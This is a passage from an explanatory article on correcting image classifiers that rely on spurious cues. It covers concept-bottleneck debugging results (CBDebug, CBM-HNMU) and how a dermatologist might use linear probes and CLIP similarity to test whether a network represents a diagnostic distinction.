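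| | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc bottleneck, Waterbirds | Post-hoc bottleneck, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Removed, then CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removal alone gained about 2.5 points in PIP-Net but lost more than ten in the post-hoc bottleneck. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the bottleneck suffered because it used only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 in PIP-Net, so removal left few. The researchers also didn't rescale the remaining weights. Rescaling accounted for most of the gain in the earlier pruning study, but fine-tuning still gained about twice as much as the edit in that study.

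Ordinary retraining brought the background cue back. The bottleneck's main concepts for landbirds originally included "forest" and "tree". After these were removed and the model was retrained in the ordinary way, "bamboo" appeared among the main concepts. After CBDebug, the top five concepts all described birds.

CBDebug did best in all four columns, but its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points for the post-hoc bottleneck on Waterbirds. In that setting, reweighting without the added pictures did slightly better, at 55.6%. The students agreed on only about half of the concepts to remove from the bottleneck, compared with 98% and 82% for PIP-Net's patches on the two datasets. Pictures may be easier to judge than words such as "green primary color".

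Reweighting needs some counterexamples in the training data. If all 50 waterbirds were on beaches, there would be no waterbirds elsewhere to give more weight to. An edit can work without counterexamples. Marks and colleagues, for example, removed a gender cue even though all the professors in their training data were men.

### Carrying corrections back into the network

A corrected concept bottleneck can be less accurate than the network it came from. *Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the bottleneck only as a temporary teacher. Its method, CBM-HNMU, finds classes that a network often confuses and trains a concept bottleneck to imitate the network on those classes. It removes concepts that contribute to mistakes, then trains the original network to match the corrected bottleneck.

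Suppose the network gives a photograph a 50% chance of being a bougainvillea, 30% of being a sword lily and 20% of being something else. The corrected bottleneck favors sword lily over bougainvillea, 75% to 25%. The program splits the two flowers' combined 80% in those proportions, so the targets become 20% for bougainvillea and 60% for sword lily. The other classes keep their 20%, which limits how much the correction harms what the network already does well.

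In one such case, the network's reliance on the centre of the flower, which looks similar in both species, fell from 0.11 to 0.05 on the researchers' scale.

The gains were small, averaging about one percentage point and reaching 2.64 at most. In the six comparisons that included removing random concepts as a control, the control produced about 40% of the gain on average. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the extra training, which used validation pictures the network had not trained on.

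A program, not an expert, selected the concepts, and 30 volunteers later rated whether they matched features that people find confusing. An expert could select the concepts instead, but Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether that would work better.

### When the activations are the same

Suppose a dermatologist can distinguish a blue-whitish veil, a sign of melanoma, from harmless blue pigment. A network gives two photographs the same activations:

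| Photograph | Expert's judgement | Activations | Score with readout (1.0, 0.5) | Score with readout (−2.0, 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Veil | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | Harmless pigment | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0 |

Every readout gives both photographs the same score. Renaming the units doesn't change this, and any edit that applies the same rule to both photographs changes them equally. The dermatologist could tell the program to edit only photograph A, but then she would be making the diagnosis herself. Prompting a model that accepts images has the same limit. If the image encoder produces the same numbers for both photographs, the same prompt leads to the same answer.

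Activations rarely match exactly, so a more likely problem is that they differ by too little to be useful. If the veil changes an activation by 0.01 and the lighting changes it by 0.1, a large readout weight magnifies both changes. The lighting's effect is still ten times larger and obscures the veil's.

The dermatologist can test for this with a linear probe on the frozen activations. She labels, say, 100 photographs that show a veil and 100 that show harmless pigment. A program trains the probe on 140 of them and tests it on the other 60. The separate test is essential because a linear probe can usually fit even random labels perfectly when it has 512 activations per photograph and only 140 examples.

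With 60 balanced test photographs, guessing gives an average accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. A result of 57% is weak evidence that the network represents the difference, while 80% is strong evidence. The two groups should come from the same clinics and cameras, or the probe may learn to recognise the camera. All photographs of the same patient should be in the same part of the split.

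If the probe succeeds, the network contains the information and retraining the readout is worth trying. Adding or subtracting the probe's direction may still not work, as the AxBench probes showed. If the probe fails, the network may lack the distinction, 140 examples may be too few, or the information may be in a form that a linear classifier can't read. Collecting more examples or trying a slightly more complex probe can help tell these apart.

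Earlier layers are also worth probing, because the two photographs have different pixels and the difference may persist for several layers before the network discards it. A new readout attached to one of those layers could use the difference without retraining the representation. If no layer retains a usable difference, the network has to be retrained on pictures that show the distinction or replaced with another network. This may be why fine-tuning on related birds or animals usually made it much easier to add new ones from descriptions.

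### Specialised terms

A phrase can fail even if the probe succeeds, because the model that matches words to pictures may not have learned the term. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warned that general CLIP models are less reliable for terms such as "blue whitish veil", though Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron for this term using a CLIP version trained on skin lesions.

In a test on skin lesions, Enouen and Galhotra used BioMedCLIP, a model trained on 15 million scientific images with text. GPT-3.5 chose the concepts to remove. On pictures designed to expose reliance on cues such as rulers and hair, the original classifier had an AUROC of 0.39, which is worse than guessing. Removal alone raised it to 0.42, and CBDebug raised it to 0.58, slightly better than guessing. Medical training did not make this classifier reliable, but the test doesn't show whether it failed because BioMedCLIP misunderstood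 the terms or for some other reason.

The dermatologist can use her 200 labelled photographs to answer that question for a particular term. A program ranks them by their similarity to "blue whitish veil" and calculates the AUROC. If it is close to 0.5, the phrase won't help her find a detector or sort training pictures, and she should use the labelled photographs instead.
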